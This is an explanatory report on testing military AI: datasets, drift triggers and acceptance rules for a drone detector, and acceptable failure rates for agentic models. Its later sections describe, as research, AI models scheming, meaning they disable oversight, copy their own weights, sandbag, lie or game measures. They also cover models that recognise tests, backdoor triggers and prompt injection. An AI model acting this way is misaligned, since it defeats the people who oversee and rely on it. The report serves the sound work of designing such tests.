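Some of the drone's software follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as turning for home when the battery falls to 20 per cent. A tester can read that rule, try 21, 20 and 19 per cent, and be fairly sure what will happen at 50 or 5. The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 treats AI built from hand-written rules as ordinary software and is mainly about machine learning, in which a model develops its own procedure as developers show it many examples and correct its wrong answers. Models that interpret images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and most of these have no plain meaning that a tester could check. No line of the drone's model defines a truck, so a tester who sees it find a truck under a tarpaulin cannot work out whether it would find one under branches.

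Even a new compression setting on the video link, too subtle for an analyst to notice, might make the model drop a box. Training also involves chance, so training twice on the same clips can produce two different models. Each retraining therefore produces a new test article, even if the data are unchanged.

Besides testable requirements, the guidebook recommends involving testers during research and prototyping, before a formal programme exists, because developers refine a model continually and need evaluation at every step. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For instance, engineers might prove that no change in brightness of up to 2 per cent can stop the model from drawing its box on a given image. For that image and that change, the proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials, but it does not cover other changes, such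 as fog.

### The four datasets

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out what a test plan must add for AI, and much of this concerns data. A model can memorise its training examples, so a high score on them is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. The manual separates four datasets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who sees it | Drone example (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
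| Training | Teaches the model | The developer, with access for testers | 40,000 clips from past flights |
| Validation | Lets the developer check learning and choose settings | The developer, with access for testers | 5,000 clips held back from the same flights |
| Test | Measures what the model can and cannot do once training is finished | The developer and the testers | 5,000 further clips |
| Independent test | Judges performance on new cases in operational conditions | The testers only | 4,400 clips from flights that the operational testers arranged |

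The first three are not enough because a developer can fit a model to any data it can see. An engineer who tries 50 settings and keeps the one with the best validation score is partly choosing the one that happened to suit the validation clips. The shared test dataset lets both sides run the same evaluation and compare results, but the developer can also tune the model to that dataset.

The independent test dataset must share no items with the other three. The department wants it to represent operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning, and mix familiar kinds of cases with new ones. It should also allow for faulty inputs, which for the drone might be blank frames or images taken through a lens half covered in mud. The programme manager and the operational testers appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data.

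The manual is unclear about which test datasets developers may see. One paragraph has developers and testers share the test datasets, but a later one has testers withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The drone office should therefore name the withheld set in its plan and list the people who may open it.

Withheld data also become less independent as the developer learns about them. If the testers give the developer the clips a model failed on so that engineers can find the fault, those clips can no longer serve as an independent test and the testers must replace them. Even a pass or fail result gives the developer a little information, which adds up over many versions. The department expects the independent dataset to grow as testers cover more of the conditions in which the system will operate, and it wants the requirements and test plans to define that growth.

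### Data cards and model cards

The plan must include a data card for each dataset and a model card for each model. A data card records where the data came from, how people collected and labelled them, and their intended use. A model card gives the model's intended use, its measured performance in relevant conditions, and its limits. It is also a natural place for metrics such as recall and precision, which the plan must include and adapt to the mission.

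The drone's data card might record that all 40,000 training clips date from May to August, that they show three types of truck, and that one contractor labelled them and a second person checked a tenth of the labels. The model card might give detection rates by light level and terrain, and warn against use in snow. An official considering a winter deployment could quickly see the problem without knowing machine learning. Because the developer will normally write both cards, the testers should check a sample of the entries against the data themselves.

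Some systems contain several models, each with its own data. If the drone used one model to find vehicles and another to tell trucks from cars, the plan would have to cover each model and the result of using them together.

### How closely the test data match the field

The department also requires operational testers to define when testing is adequate, and suggests two kinds of measure. One measures how far the test dataset goes beyond the training dataset. The other measures how well the test dataset matches the operational environment, including whether it contains the combinations of features found in the field. Testers need both, because clips from an Arctic exercise would be very different from the training data, but testers would learn little from them about forest tracks in autumn.

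The manual gives no formula or minimum score for either. For the second measure, the drone team could add a fourth factor, whether a net covers the vehicle, to light, terrain and clutter, making 16 combinations. If the independent clips include 12 of them, coverage is 75 per cent. But if the missing four are those with nets in woodland, and planners expect 45 per cent of convoys to travel in those conditions, coverage weighted by expected use is only 55 per cent. The plan should state which figure counts and what value is high enough, because a team that could choose after collecting its clips would be tempted to report the higher one.

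### Testing analysts and the model together

Operational testing already covers the whole unit. Under the manual, the plan also needs a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming, including how people work with a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. Testers examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The department also calls for measuring operators' mental and physical state.

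In the drone trial, testers could switch to a version of the model that makes planned mistakes and time how long analysts take to notice. They could also ask analysts to guess, before seeing the model's boxes, which vehicles it will miss, because analysts who guess well know where to look for themselves.

An update can make that knowledge out of date. Suppose analysts have learned that the model misses trucks parked against a tree line, and they now search tree lines by eye. The developer fixes this fault, but the new version misses more trucks in shadow on open ground. The unit might then report fewer trucks even though the model's overall detection rate is higher, because the analysts are still searching the tree lines. A test of the model alone would miss any drop in the number of trucks the unit reports.

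### Monitoring and retest triggers

The plan must contain a system monitoring plan, and the programme manager must set criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding. The testers have to support the timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in the inputs a model receives. They also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version. The manual sets no figures for any of this, so each programme has to choose its own.

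Triggers are easy to write for changes the programme makes itself, such as new training, a different camera or a new source of data. The department also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on other hardware. If the developer compressed the drone model to fit the drone's onboard computer, the office would have a new test article even without retraining.

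Changes in the field are harder to notice. Analysts see every false alarm, but nobody sees a truck that the model and the analyst both missed, so detection can get worse without complaints. The drone office could run a weekly audit to catch this. Two people who cannot see the model's boxes would search randomly selected dusk video until they had found 100 vehicles, then count how many the model missed.

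Suppose the fielded version boxes 92 per cent of vehicles at dusk, so a weekly audit of 100 vehicles normally finds about eight misses. The unit needs the model to box about 89.5 per cent, so the office might set the trigger at 11 misses. But even if nothing had changed, chance would produce 11 or more misses in about 18 per cent of weeks, and people would soon ignore the alarm. A trigger of 16 misses would reduce false alarms to about 0.6 per cent of weeks, which still gives about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm over a year. With that trigger, a single audit would detect a fall to 80 per cent about 87 per cent of the time. It would detect a fall to 88 per cent, which is below the unit's threshold, only about one time in seven, so the office also needs a second trigger based on the combined results of several weeks. These figures assume that the model misses each vehicle independently,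 so haze or a single large convoy would make them less reliable.

Retraining on video from the field also gives an enemy a chance to influence what the model learns. The manual extends live-fire testing to attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train or test a model. An enemy could drive trucks disguised as hay wagons past the drone for a month, hoping that the people labelling the video would mistake them for wagons and so teach the next version to ignore them.

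### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

The manual applies mainly to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, as the drone model does. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to make a series of choices that lead to a goal, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The department promised to update the manual when testing procedures for these two kinds of AI had matured.

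That had not happened by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's list of manuals, with entries up to 10 July, still showed the original December 2024 version with no changes. The department's list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, with entries up to 28 August, showed no changes to the two parent instructions on testing. As of April 2026, DAU's log of policy changes listed no new edition of the February 2025 guidebook, which had left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning for later.

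The language model that turns analysts' reports into messages for patrols therefore falls outside the manual. The office still has to test it, because the general instruction on operational testing covers all systems. But the office has no official procedure for building an independent dataset for free text or for deciding what should count as drift in it. Such a model can also do far more than write messages, which makes failure rates harder to set.

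### What the software pathway leaves to local judgement

Even for supervised learning, a programme office must first find the rules that apply. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the guidance on the software pathway is specific enough to act on. They invented a programme that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and traced it through the documents a programme must write in its planning phase. For comparison, they did the same with a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. One of the two, who has worked in defence acquisition, then rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

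| Concern | Rating for the AI programme | What the office has to work out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit, but only with supplementary guidance | Which supplementary documents to use |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Records of origin, quality of labels, dataset versions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after release | Partial | Signs of drift, and triggers for retraining and renewed approval |
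| Human oversight | Partial | Review points and criteria for a decision |

The core testing documents call for a test strategy and automated, continuous testing. AI-specific content, such as criteria for a system whose results vary, is in separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. A team that never found that guidance might test the model like ordinary software. Lugo and Davis also warn that offices may treat a retrained model as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs. The core guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, so the gaps seem to come from the learned model rather than the pathway as a whole.

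The study is a single rater's analysis of documents and does not show how real programmes behave. Its list of documents, compiled in November 2025, also leaves out Manual 5000.101, the department's main manual on operational testing of AI, which requires data cards, a record of data and model versions, and criteria for retesting. Including the manual would narrow at least the gaps on data and on management after release, but it would not close them, because the manual sets no standard for label quality and no threshold at which drift requires action. The omission also gives some support to the study's criticism that the guidance is scattered, since a busy programme office could miss a manual that a specialist study overlooked.

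Lugo and Davis propose adding an AI branch to the software pathway. Programmes on this branch would have to cover training data and specify what triggers retraining, a return to an earlier version and renewed approval. They would include this information in documents that every programme already has to write.

### The objection that a fixed plan is too slow

Better guidance would not satisfy critics who think a plan written early is the wrong tool for a system that changes every month. They argue that the model, the threat and the best way to test may all have changed by the time the approver signs the plan, and that testers will spend their effort complying with an obsolete document.

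GAO's audit of weapons testing gives this argument some support. In June 2025 the auditors found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with ten years for a similar group in 2019. Leading companies work in short cycles, testing a design with users and changing it until they have a product worth releasing. Pentagon policy requires test plans to take this iterative approach only on the software pathway, although every programme must repeat its cybersecurity tests. Late reporting adds to the delay. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that programmes traditionally did not receive test findings, including known faults, until someone had signed the final report.

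Pentagon leaders have since pushed harder for speed. A November 2025 memorandum on acquisition ordered the department to reduce test oversight, streamline test requirements and adopt an adaptable approach to testing. GAO had nearly finished its audit by then and did not assess the changes. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that calls for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release. The strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and it lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate.

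The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with the usual deadline for test plans, which is also 30 days before a decision. If every new model needed its own approved plan, the review alone could take the full 30 days. The target mainly concerns general-purpose models, which the AI manual does not cover, but an office with a small vehicle detector will face the same pressure.

The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. The law requires major programmes to hold an initial operational test, but the rule about a withheld dataset appears only in a manual, so the board could presumably waive it. The manual lets DOT&E approve exceptions for programmes on its oversight list. Neither document specifies which body would prevail in a disagreement.

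The Department of War wants to replace long preparation with continuous experiments in the field, get operators' feedback within days, and base funding decisions mainly on usage and effect on the mission. This feedback would quickly expose a confusing screen or too many false alarms. It would be much worse at exposing missed trucks, because analysts can like a model without knowing what it misses.

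### What to fix and what to leave open

The objection is strong against a plan that fixes every test case and date, but much weaker against one that fixes only how the office will decide. Iterative testing needs a stable standard anyway, because without one nobody can tell whether the latest cycle improved the system. The drone office could divide its plan like this.

| Changes need the approver's agreement | Changes need only an entry in the version record |
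|---|---|
| The mission measure and its threshold | New clips in the independent dataset |
| The rule for accepting a new version, including the number of clips and the confidence required | Dates and order of test events |
| The baseline version for comparisons | Test software and automation |
| The triggers for retesting | Extra conditions, such as a new type of net |
| The removal of any clip or condition | Corrections to labels, with the old label kept |

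A version control system records each change with its author and date, and keeps the earlier versions. The testers can then rerun an old model on today's clips, or today's model on the original ones. They need this because the independent dataset will grow, and a model that scores 91 per cent on this month's clips may be better than one that scored 92 per cent on last month's.

Two restrictions stop testers from using the right-hand column to get around the left. They may add clips freely but need approval to remove any, so they cannot drop the hard cases on their own. They must also enter new clips in the record before any candidate model runs on them. Otherwise someone could look at the results first and add only the clips that the favoured model got right.

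The plan should specify which changes fall outside the rule and require the office to get a new approval. For example, if the commander removed the analyst, or the developer replaced the camera with a radar, the old measures might no longer describe the mission. The plan could also include an emergency rule that lets one unit use a new version for 14 days after a shorter test, with the permission expiring automatically. Officials could then handle urgent requests quickly under terms they had already agreed to.

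A rule fixed in this way can still be wrong. The two-point limit on lost performance is a judgement, and experience might show that a one-point loss matters or that a three-point loss does not. The approver can change the limit between updates, but not while deciding on a candidate whose score is already known.

### One update of the drone model

Suppose units have used version 1 since August. In the second week of October, the audit shows that the model missed 21 of 100 vehicles at dusk, well above the trigger of 16. Forty of the 100 vehicles were under a new type of camouflage net, and the model missed 16 of those. The office warns the units, and analysts start searching for netted trucks by eye.

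The developer receives field video of the nets and retrains the model. Meanwhile, the testers put captured nets on their own trucks and film 200 new dusk clips. They add the clips to the independent dataset, log the date, and never show them to the developer. The first candidate finds the nets but scores four points lower in daylight, so the testers reject it and record the attempt. They then run the second candidate, version 2, on the same withheld clips as version 1.

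| Withheld clips | Number | Version 1 boxes the vehicle | Version 2 boxes the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,200 | 2,090 (95%) | 2,068 (94%) |
| Dusk, original conditions | 2,200 | 2,024 (92%) | 2,046 (93%) |
| Dusk, new net | 200 | 118 (59%) | 174 (87%) |

The acceptance rule allows a fall of at most two percentage points at either light level, and the plan requires 95 per cent confidence that the fall is within that limit. By day, version 2 is one point worse. Both versions found 2,000 of the vehicles, version 1 alone found 90, version 2 alone found 68, and both missed the rest. If the clips are treated as independent, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true fall is less than about 1.94 points, so version 2 narrowly passes. If the plan had not stated a confidence level, someone could have accepted an observed fall of 1.9 points, which would be consistent with a true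 fall of nearly three.

At dusk the testers also check whether the unit can meet its mission threshold again. If 40 per cent of trucks carry the new net, version 2 should box 0.6 × 93 + 0.4 × 87 = 90.6 per cent of them, compared with 78.8 per cent for version 1. The unit needs about 89.5 per cent. The estimate is uncertain because there are only 200 clips with nets. Even so, the testers can be more than 85 per cent confident that version 2 reaches that level, and the plan requires 80 per cent confidence. Version 2 raises seven false alarms an hour instead of six, but the plan would require a new trial with analysts only if there were more than eight an hour.

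The decision authority releases version 2 in the first week of November, about three weeks after the audit, without a new plan. Version 1 stays installed so that units can go back to it. The analysts get a short briefing on the changes, because version 2 may miss trucks in different places from the ones they learned to check.

The result depends on the share of trucks with nets. If that share rose above about 59 per cent, the model would again box too few vehicles, and if every truck had a net, analysts would report only about 83 per cent in time. The testers therefore propose a new trigger, which the approver accepts. The office will retest if more than half the vehicles in an audit carry the net.

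Version 2 lost a point in daytime detection, but the plan names version 1 as the baseline, so version 3 will have to stay within two points of version 1's 95 per cent, not version 2's 94. If the office compared each version only with the one before it, five updates that each lost 1.5 points could all pass, and daytime detection would have fallen from 95 to 87.5 per cent.

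## Setting acceptable failure rates for general-purpose and agentic models

The drone office can set a detection rate for its vehicle model because that model does one job. The language model that writes messages to patrols could do many other jobs and, with access to the right software, could act without waiting for an analyst. The Pentagon's AI manual does not cover such models, so an office that wants to limit how often such a model deceives its users has to find its own method.

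### General-purpose models in the US military

Many offices already face this problem. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives staff access to commercial models for back-office and similar work. Harper (2026) reported that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September, about half a million of them almost every day. Staff had also built 100,000 agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said a model could draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take staff 200 hours.

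Commanders also use these models in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

The models in these systems can change quickly. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the software for all lawful purposes. After talks broke down, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved to other vendors' models by 10 September. In May the Pentagon had raised the number of vendors cleared for its most highly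 classified networks from one to eight. Having more vendors makes it less dependent on any one company, but each model needs its own tests, because a low failure rate for Claude doesn't show that Grok's is also low.

Little is public about those tests, including whether officials set any failure rates in advance. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had first gone through months of security testing. Security tests can reveal ways to steal data or break into a system without measuring how often the model misleads an authorised user.

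In June the department launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) notes that the announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". A presidential memorandum the same month made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry found that it did not name an office to do the assurance work or direct any funding to it.

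### The proposal to set failure rates in advance

In October 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposed that agencies define acceptable failure rates before testing starts and record them in the TEMP. The plan would also list the tests and fix their number, the time and resources for them, and the testers' access to the model. The agency would then compare the results with the plan to decide whether the model was reliable and controllable enough. Pistillo and Stix were researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception and would probably gain work if governments required these tests.

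The tests are mainly for detecting scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. Pistillo and Stix list eight forms. A model might disable its oversight, copy its own weights to another computer, underperform on purpose, sabotage a task, secretly report information to outsiders, game the measure of its success, gain access to a restricted tool, or lie. Pistillo and Stix compare the tests to a background check, because no known test can show that a model will behave as intended, although some can show that it does not. The proposal also includes tests of the safeguards meant to limit the harm if a scheming model passes.

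Testing would begin in controlled developmental conditions. Models that did well would move to operational tests, starting with low-stakes work on unclassified information, such as document automation. If a monitoring program flagged a suspicious output during this work, testers could record the situation and rerun it thousands of times in simulation to see what the model might have done next.

The agency also has to decide whose intentions count. As Pistillo and Stix point out, a model can follow its developer's rules and still conflict with what a government user wants, for instance if the rules protect privacy and the user gathers intelligence. If the model openly refuses such a request, the user knows it has not complied, but if it secretly does the work badly, the user may rely on the result. A plan that counted both as "non-compliance" would hide this difference.

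### How much misbehaviour to tolerate

The acceptable failure rate depends on how the model will be used. A false statement in a draft that three people will check does less harm than one in a targeting recommendation. The acceptable rate also depends on how strongly the test provoked the behaviour. Testers sometimes give a model a harmful goal, tell it about its situation and urge it to pursue the goal at any cost. Pistillo and Stix think some failures under this pressure may be acceptable, even if they would be completely unacceptable had the model developed the goal by itself.

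The drone office's superiors might set these limits on false reports by an agent. All the figures are invented.

| Use | Testers give the agent a conflicting goal and press it to pursue it | Testers give it no conflicting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting summaries that staff check | 10% | 2% |
| Confirming that patrols have received messages | 2% | 0.25% |
| Recommending targets | 0.1% | None in 10,000 tests |

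Pistillo and Stix say the acceptable failure rate could be 0 per cent for some uses. No amount of testing can show that a rate is exactly zero, so the last limit sets a number of tests instead. If the system has no failures in those tests, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

The higher limits in the middle column are appropriate only if nobody will press the agent this way in the field, and in a war somebody might. Agents often read outside documents, and Richard and colleagues cite research showing that models can mistake instructions hidden in such documents for commands. An enemy who planted the right text could put the agent under the same pressure as the testers did. The office should therefore apply the stricter limit to both kinds of test if the agent reads anything an enemy could have written.

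### Filling in the template

Pistillo and Stix offer a template sentence with blanks for the agency's numbers. If the drone office connected its message model to the radio and the patrol log, the model would become an agent that sends each message, waits for the patrol to acknowledge it and records the outcome. Its worst failure would be to log an acknowledgement that never came, because the analyst would then not try to reach the patrol another way.

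As an example with invented numbers, the criterion might be that the developmental test team finds no more than two cases of intentional lying in 3,000 tests in which the patrol does not answer. The team would spend 2,000 hours red-teaming the agent, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. It would have ten people with at least three years' experience of attacking language models, $200,000 of computing time and access to the agent's written reasoning. Nobody would give the agent a conflicting goal.

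Each detail stops someone from making the test easier later. If the plan gave only the limit of two cases, a programme short of time could meet it with 50 hours of testing by beginners. Access to the agent's reasoning matters because it may be the only evidence of whether a false log entry was a lie or a mistake. The office could avoid disputes about intent by counting every false acknowledgement, since the patrol is in equal danger either way.

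The plan also needs a rule for scoring. Reading 3,000 transcripts takes a long time, so testers often use another model to judge them. But Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewording the scoring instructions, while keeping their meaning, changed the judge models' verdicts. In other work they cite, altering an agent's recorded reasoning but not its actions raised false positives by up to 90 per cent. The drone office could have people read every transcript the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest.

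If the 3,000 tests are independent, an agent whose true failure rate is exactly at the 0.25 per cent limit would pass about 2 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.05 per cent would pass about 81 per cent of the time. A pass would therefore be good evidence that the agent rarely lies about unanswered messages under the test conditions.

It would provide almost no evidence about other lies, such as a false account of which junction the agent had named. Failures that red-teamers find by hunting for weak points belong in a separate count, because they show how hard it is to make the agent fail rather than how often it fails in ordinary use. Even a low rate can matter when units use a system heavily. With 5,000 unanswered messages a month, a true rate of 0.2 per cent would produce about ten false acknowledgements.

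Pistillo and Stix concede that finding no scheming does not prove a model incapable of it. They also warn that someone could poison a model so that it misbehaves only after a certain trigger. If the trigger were a particular place name, 3,000 tests that never mentioned the place would not reveal the misbehavior.

### Whether a range binds anyone

Pistillo and Stix admit that evaluation science is not yet close to identifying a precise threshold for scheming. For now, they want agencies to use acceptable failure rates to identify clearly intolerable results. They recommend expressing the rates as a spectrum, adjusted to the use case and perhaps stricter than seems necessary.

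Giving a range is honest, because nobody can derive a limit on lying from operational facts, the way the office used the number of trucks in a convoy to set a limit for its vehicle detector. But a range can weaken the main advantage of a written plan. If the plan said only that between two and ten lies in 3,000 tests were tolerable "depending on circumstances", a manager with a deadline could decide after seeing nine that the circumstances were favourable. The proposal leaves room for this, because Pistillo and Stix say only that the agency should consider whether to proceed to operational tests if a model exceeds its acceptable rate in developmental testing.

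A range can still be binding if the plan attaches an action to each part of it. The drone office could let the agent proceed to the field trial if it lies no more than twice, limit it to training exercises if it lies three to ten times, and return it to the developer if it lies more than ten times. Agents with different true rates of lying would have these chances of each outcome.

| True rate of lying | Field trial (0–2 lies) | Exercises only (3–10) | Back to the developer (11 or more) |
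|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 81% | 19% | Under 1% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 58% | Under 1% |
| 0.3% | Under 1% | 70% | 29% |
| 0.5% | Under 1% | 12% | 88% |

The middle range contains good agents that scored badly by chance and agents that are slightly worse than the limit. It needs a real restriction, because an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent lands there 70 per cent of the time. The official would have to explain in writing any decision to ignore the restriction, but would not have to claim that 0.25 per cent was exactly right.

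### Criteria in prototype contracts

New test guidance takes time, so Pistillo and Stix suggest using contracts in the meantime. The Pentagon buys many AI prototypes through other transaction agreements, which leave most terms open to negotiation. In June and July 2025 it hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes under these agreements. Each agreement includes success metrics, and the company can receive a follow-on production award once an official decides that its prototype has met them.

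The success metrics would include the acceptable failure rates, the number of tests and the testers' access to the model. The proposal is firmer about failure rates than about test plans, because a model that exceeded its rate should not get a production award. The developer would have a financial reason to fix the problem and would know the standard before starting work. Pistillo and Stix add that companies will probably never release these custom models to the public, so outside researchers would have no later chance to find problems the Pentagon missed.

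The contract could still fail to protect users. Success metrics may include subjective measures, and an official who wanted the model could rely on those. The production award might also cover later versions that nobody had tested, unless the agreement required testing each one. A developer whose payment depends on a low rate of deception also has a reason to train the model on similar tests, which may teach it to recognise them.

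Contracts may have to set acceptable failure rates for some time. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a section that requires a framework for assessing AI across the Defense Department, with performance standards and testing procedures. The framework is due by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The department must then assess its major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, Lawfare reported. Failure limits that varied by use would suit those standards well.

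### Models that recognise tests

A failure rate measured in a test is useful only if the model behaves similarly in service. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of a misleading pass. A model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, which is within the limit of 10 per cent, but other evidence suggests that it schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in service. Its rate in service would then be 25 per cent, more than twice the limit.

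Models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The benchmark measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would notice one unprompted or act on the suspicion.

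Testers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this misses many cases in which the model recognises the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that such remarks were extremely rare in its experiments and treats their frequency as a lower bound. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counts of such remarks may be unreliable. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic instead looked inside its models and found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of tests for destructive coding, against fewer than 1 per cent of real conversations.

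The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some tasks may have been both more artificial and easier to refuse. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing to pour a liquid might be the "correct" response to a simulated test, but then guessed that the test probably required pouring and poured the liquid.

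*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests. An agency whose plan depended on that assessment would have had no result to compare with its limit.

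A plan can allow for this by requiring the same test in two settings. The drone office could run 3,000 unanswered messages in an artificial scenario and another 3,000 in replays of real radio traffic. Suppose the agent lied twice in the artificial tests and ten times in the replays. The combined rate would be 0.2 per cent, under the limit of 0.25, but the replay rate would be 0.33 per cent. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that, in general, an average over two settings cannot reveal the difference between them. The office should therefore apply its limit to the replays alone.

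It could also use the software from *EvalDetectBench* to check how easily a model identifies the replays as tests. Replays can't cover every behaviour, though. Few offices have records of an agent having the chance to copy itself to another computer, for example, so testers have to invent the opportunity. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that realistic traps of this kind are hard to build and need constant updating as models get better at spotting them.

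### Agents in military command

Agents create a further problem because a measured failure rate applies in the field only if the system there is still the one that testers measured. Richard and colleagues examined this assumption and seven others. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, Britain and NATO, and worked out what testers must assume about a system to rely on each practice. They then compared the eight assumptions with seven properties of agents, such as memory that lasts between sessions, and traced the consequences through invented command scenarios. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the agents' properties weakened all eight assumptions.

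| What test methods assume | Property of agents that weakens it | Example in military command |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample them | Open-ended actions | Two troop transfers look alike, but one leaves the main attack without a screen |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Agents look for their own information | An agent that maps ships chooses which sensors to query |
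| The connected tools and systems stay the same | The set of connections grows | An ally's system joins the network after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Variation builds up from step to step | Two staffs enter the same problem and get different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Lasting memory | An agent passes its old guesses to the next watch along with its observations |
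| The objective stays fixed | Agents adjust their own priorities | A commander cannot tell new intelligence from a misread order |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents delegate to other agents | Supply and strike plans each work alone but assume different dates |
| A person can supervise the system | Several of these properties together | Officers approve changes faster than they can check them |

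These problems make it harder to say what a failure rate measures. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error at each step, and the errors are independent, a 50-step task has about a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one. In practice each step affects the next, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and testers can find it only by running whole tasks.

Combining models can also produce failures that neither shows alone. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker using two models together got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent when attacking either model separately. Unlike a command system, this combination was deliberately hostile, but the result shows why separate limits for each model are not enough.

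The study infers most of the problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods. It includes no experiments and does not measure how badly existing tests perform on real command agents. It also uses only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems.

They conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command", but that narrower claims may become possible as methods mature. Testers could limit an agent to a stated role, judge its whole sequence of actions as well as the outcome, block certain actions with separate software and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Some evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in service, and an approval would need an expiry date and a named official responsible for the remaining risk.

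The plan could limit the drone agent to messaging three named patrols over one radio network. A separate program would compare each logged acknowledgement with the radio's record and reject any that did not match, so a fabricated acknowledgement would not reach the analyst. The testers would repeat the 3,000 tests with the memory the agent had built up in the field. The agent's approval would lapse after 60 days, or sooner if the office gave it another tool, and the responsible official would then have to renew the approval or switch the agent off.

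## What advance commitment adds over ad hoc testing

The main drawback of testing a model without a plan is that a bad model becomes much more likely to pass. A busy drone office might still skip the plan and just run some tests to see how its model does, because agreeing on limits, sample sizes and decision rules can take months.

Suppose the model is too poor to field, and the office could judge it on any of ten measures, such as detection at dusk, false alarms per hour or the time analysts take to report. The model has a 5 per cent chance of passing each measure by luck. If the office names one measure in advance, the model passes 5 per cent of the time. If the office chooses the measure after seeing all ten results, it rejects the model only when the model fails all ten. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the bad model passes about 40 per cent of the time.

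This assumes that the ten results are independent. In practice they are correlated, so the true figure would lie between 5 and 40 per cent. For example, a model that performs badly at dusk will probably also slow the analysts down.

An office can use ten measures safely if it counts them beforehand and sets a stricter standard for each. If a bad model had a 0.5 per cent chance of passing each measure, its chance of passing at least one of the ten would be just under 5 per cent. Nobody can make this correction after ad hoc testing, because nobody knows how many measures the testers tried. The same problem arises if a tester looked at only one result but would have tried another measure had that result been bad.

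### Stopping early, dropping cases and testing many versions

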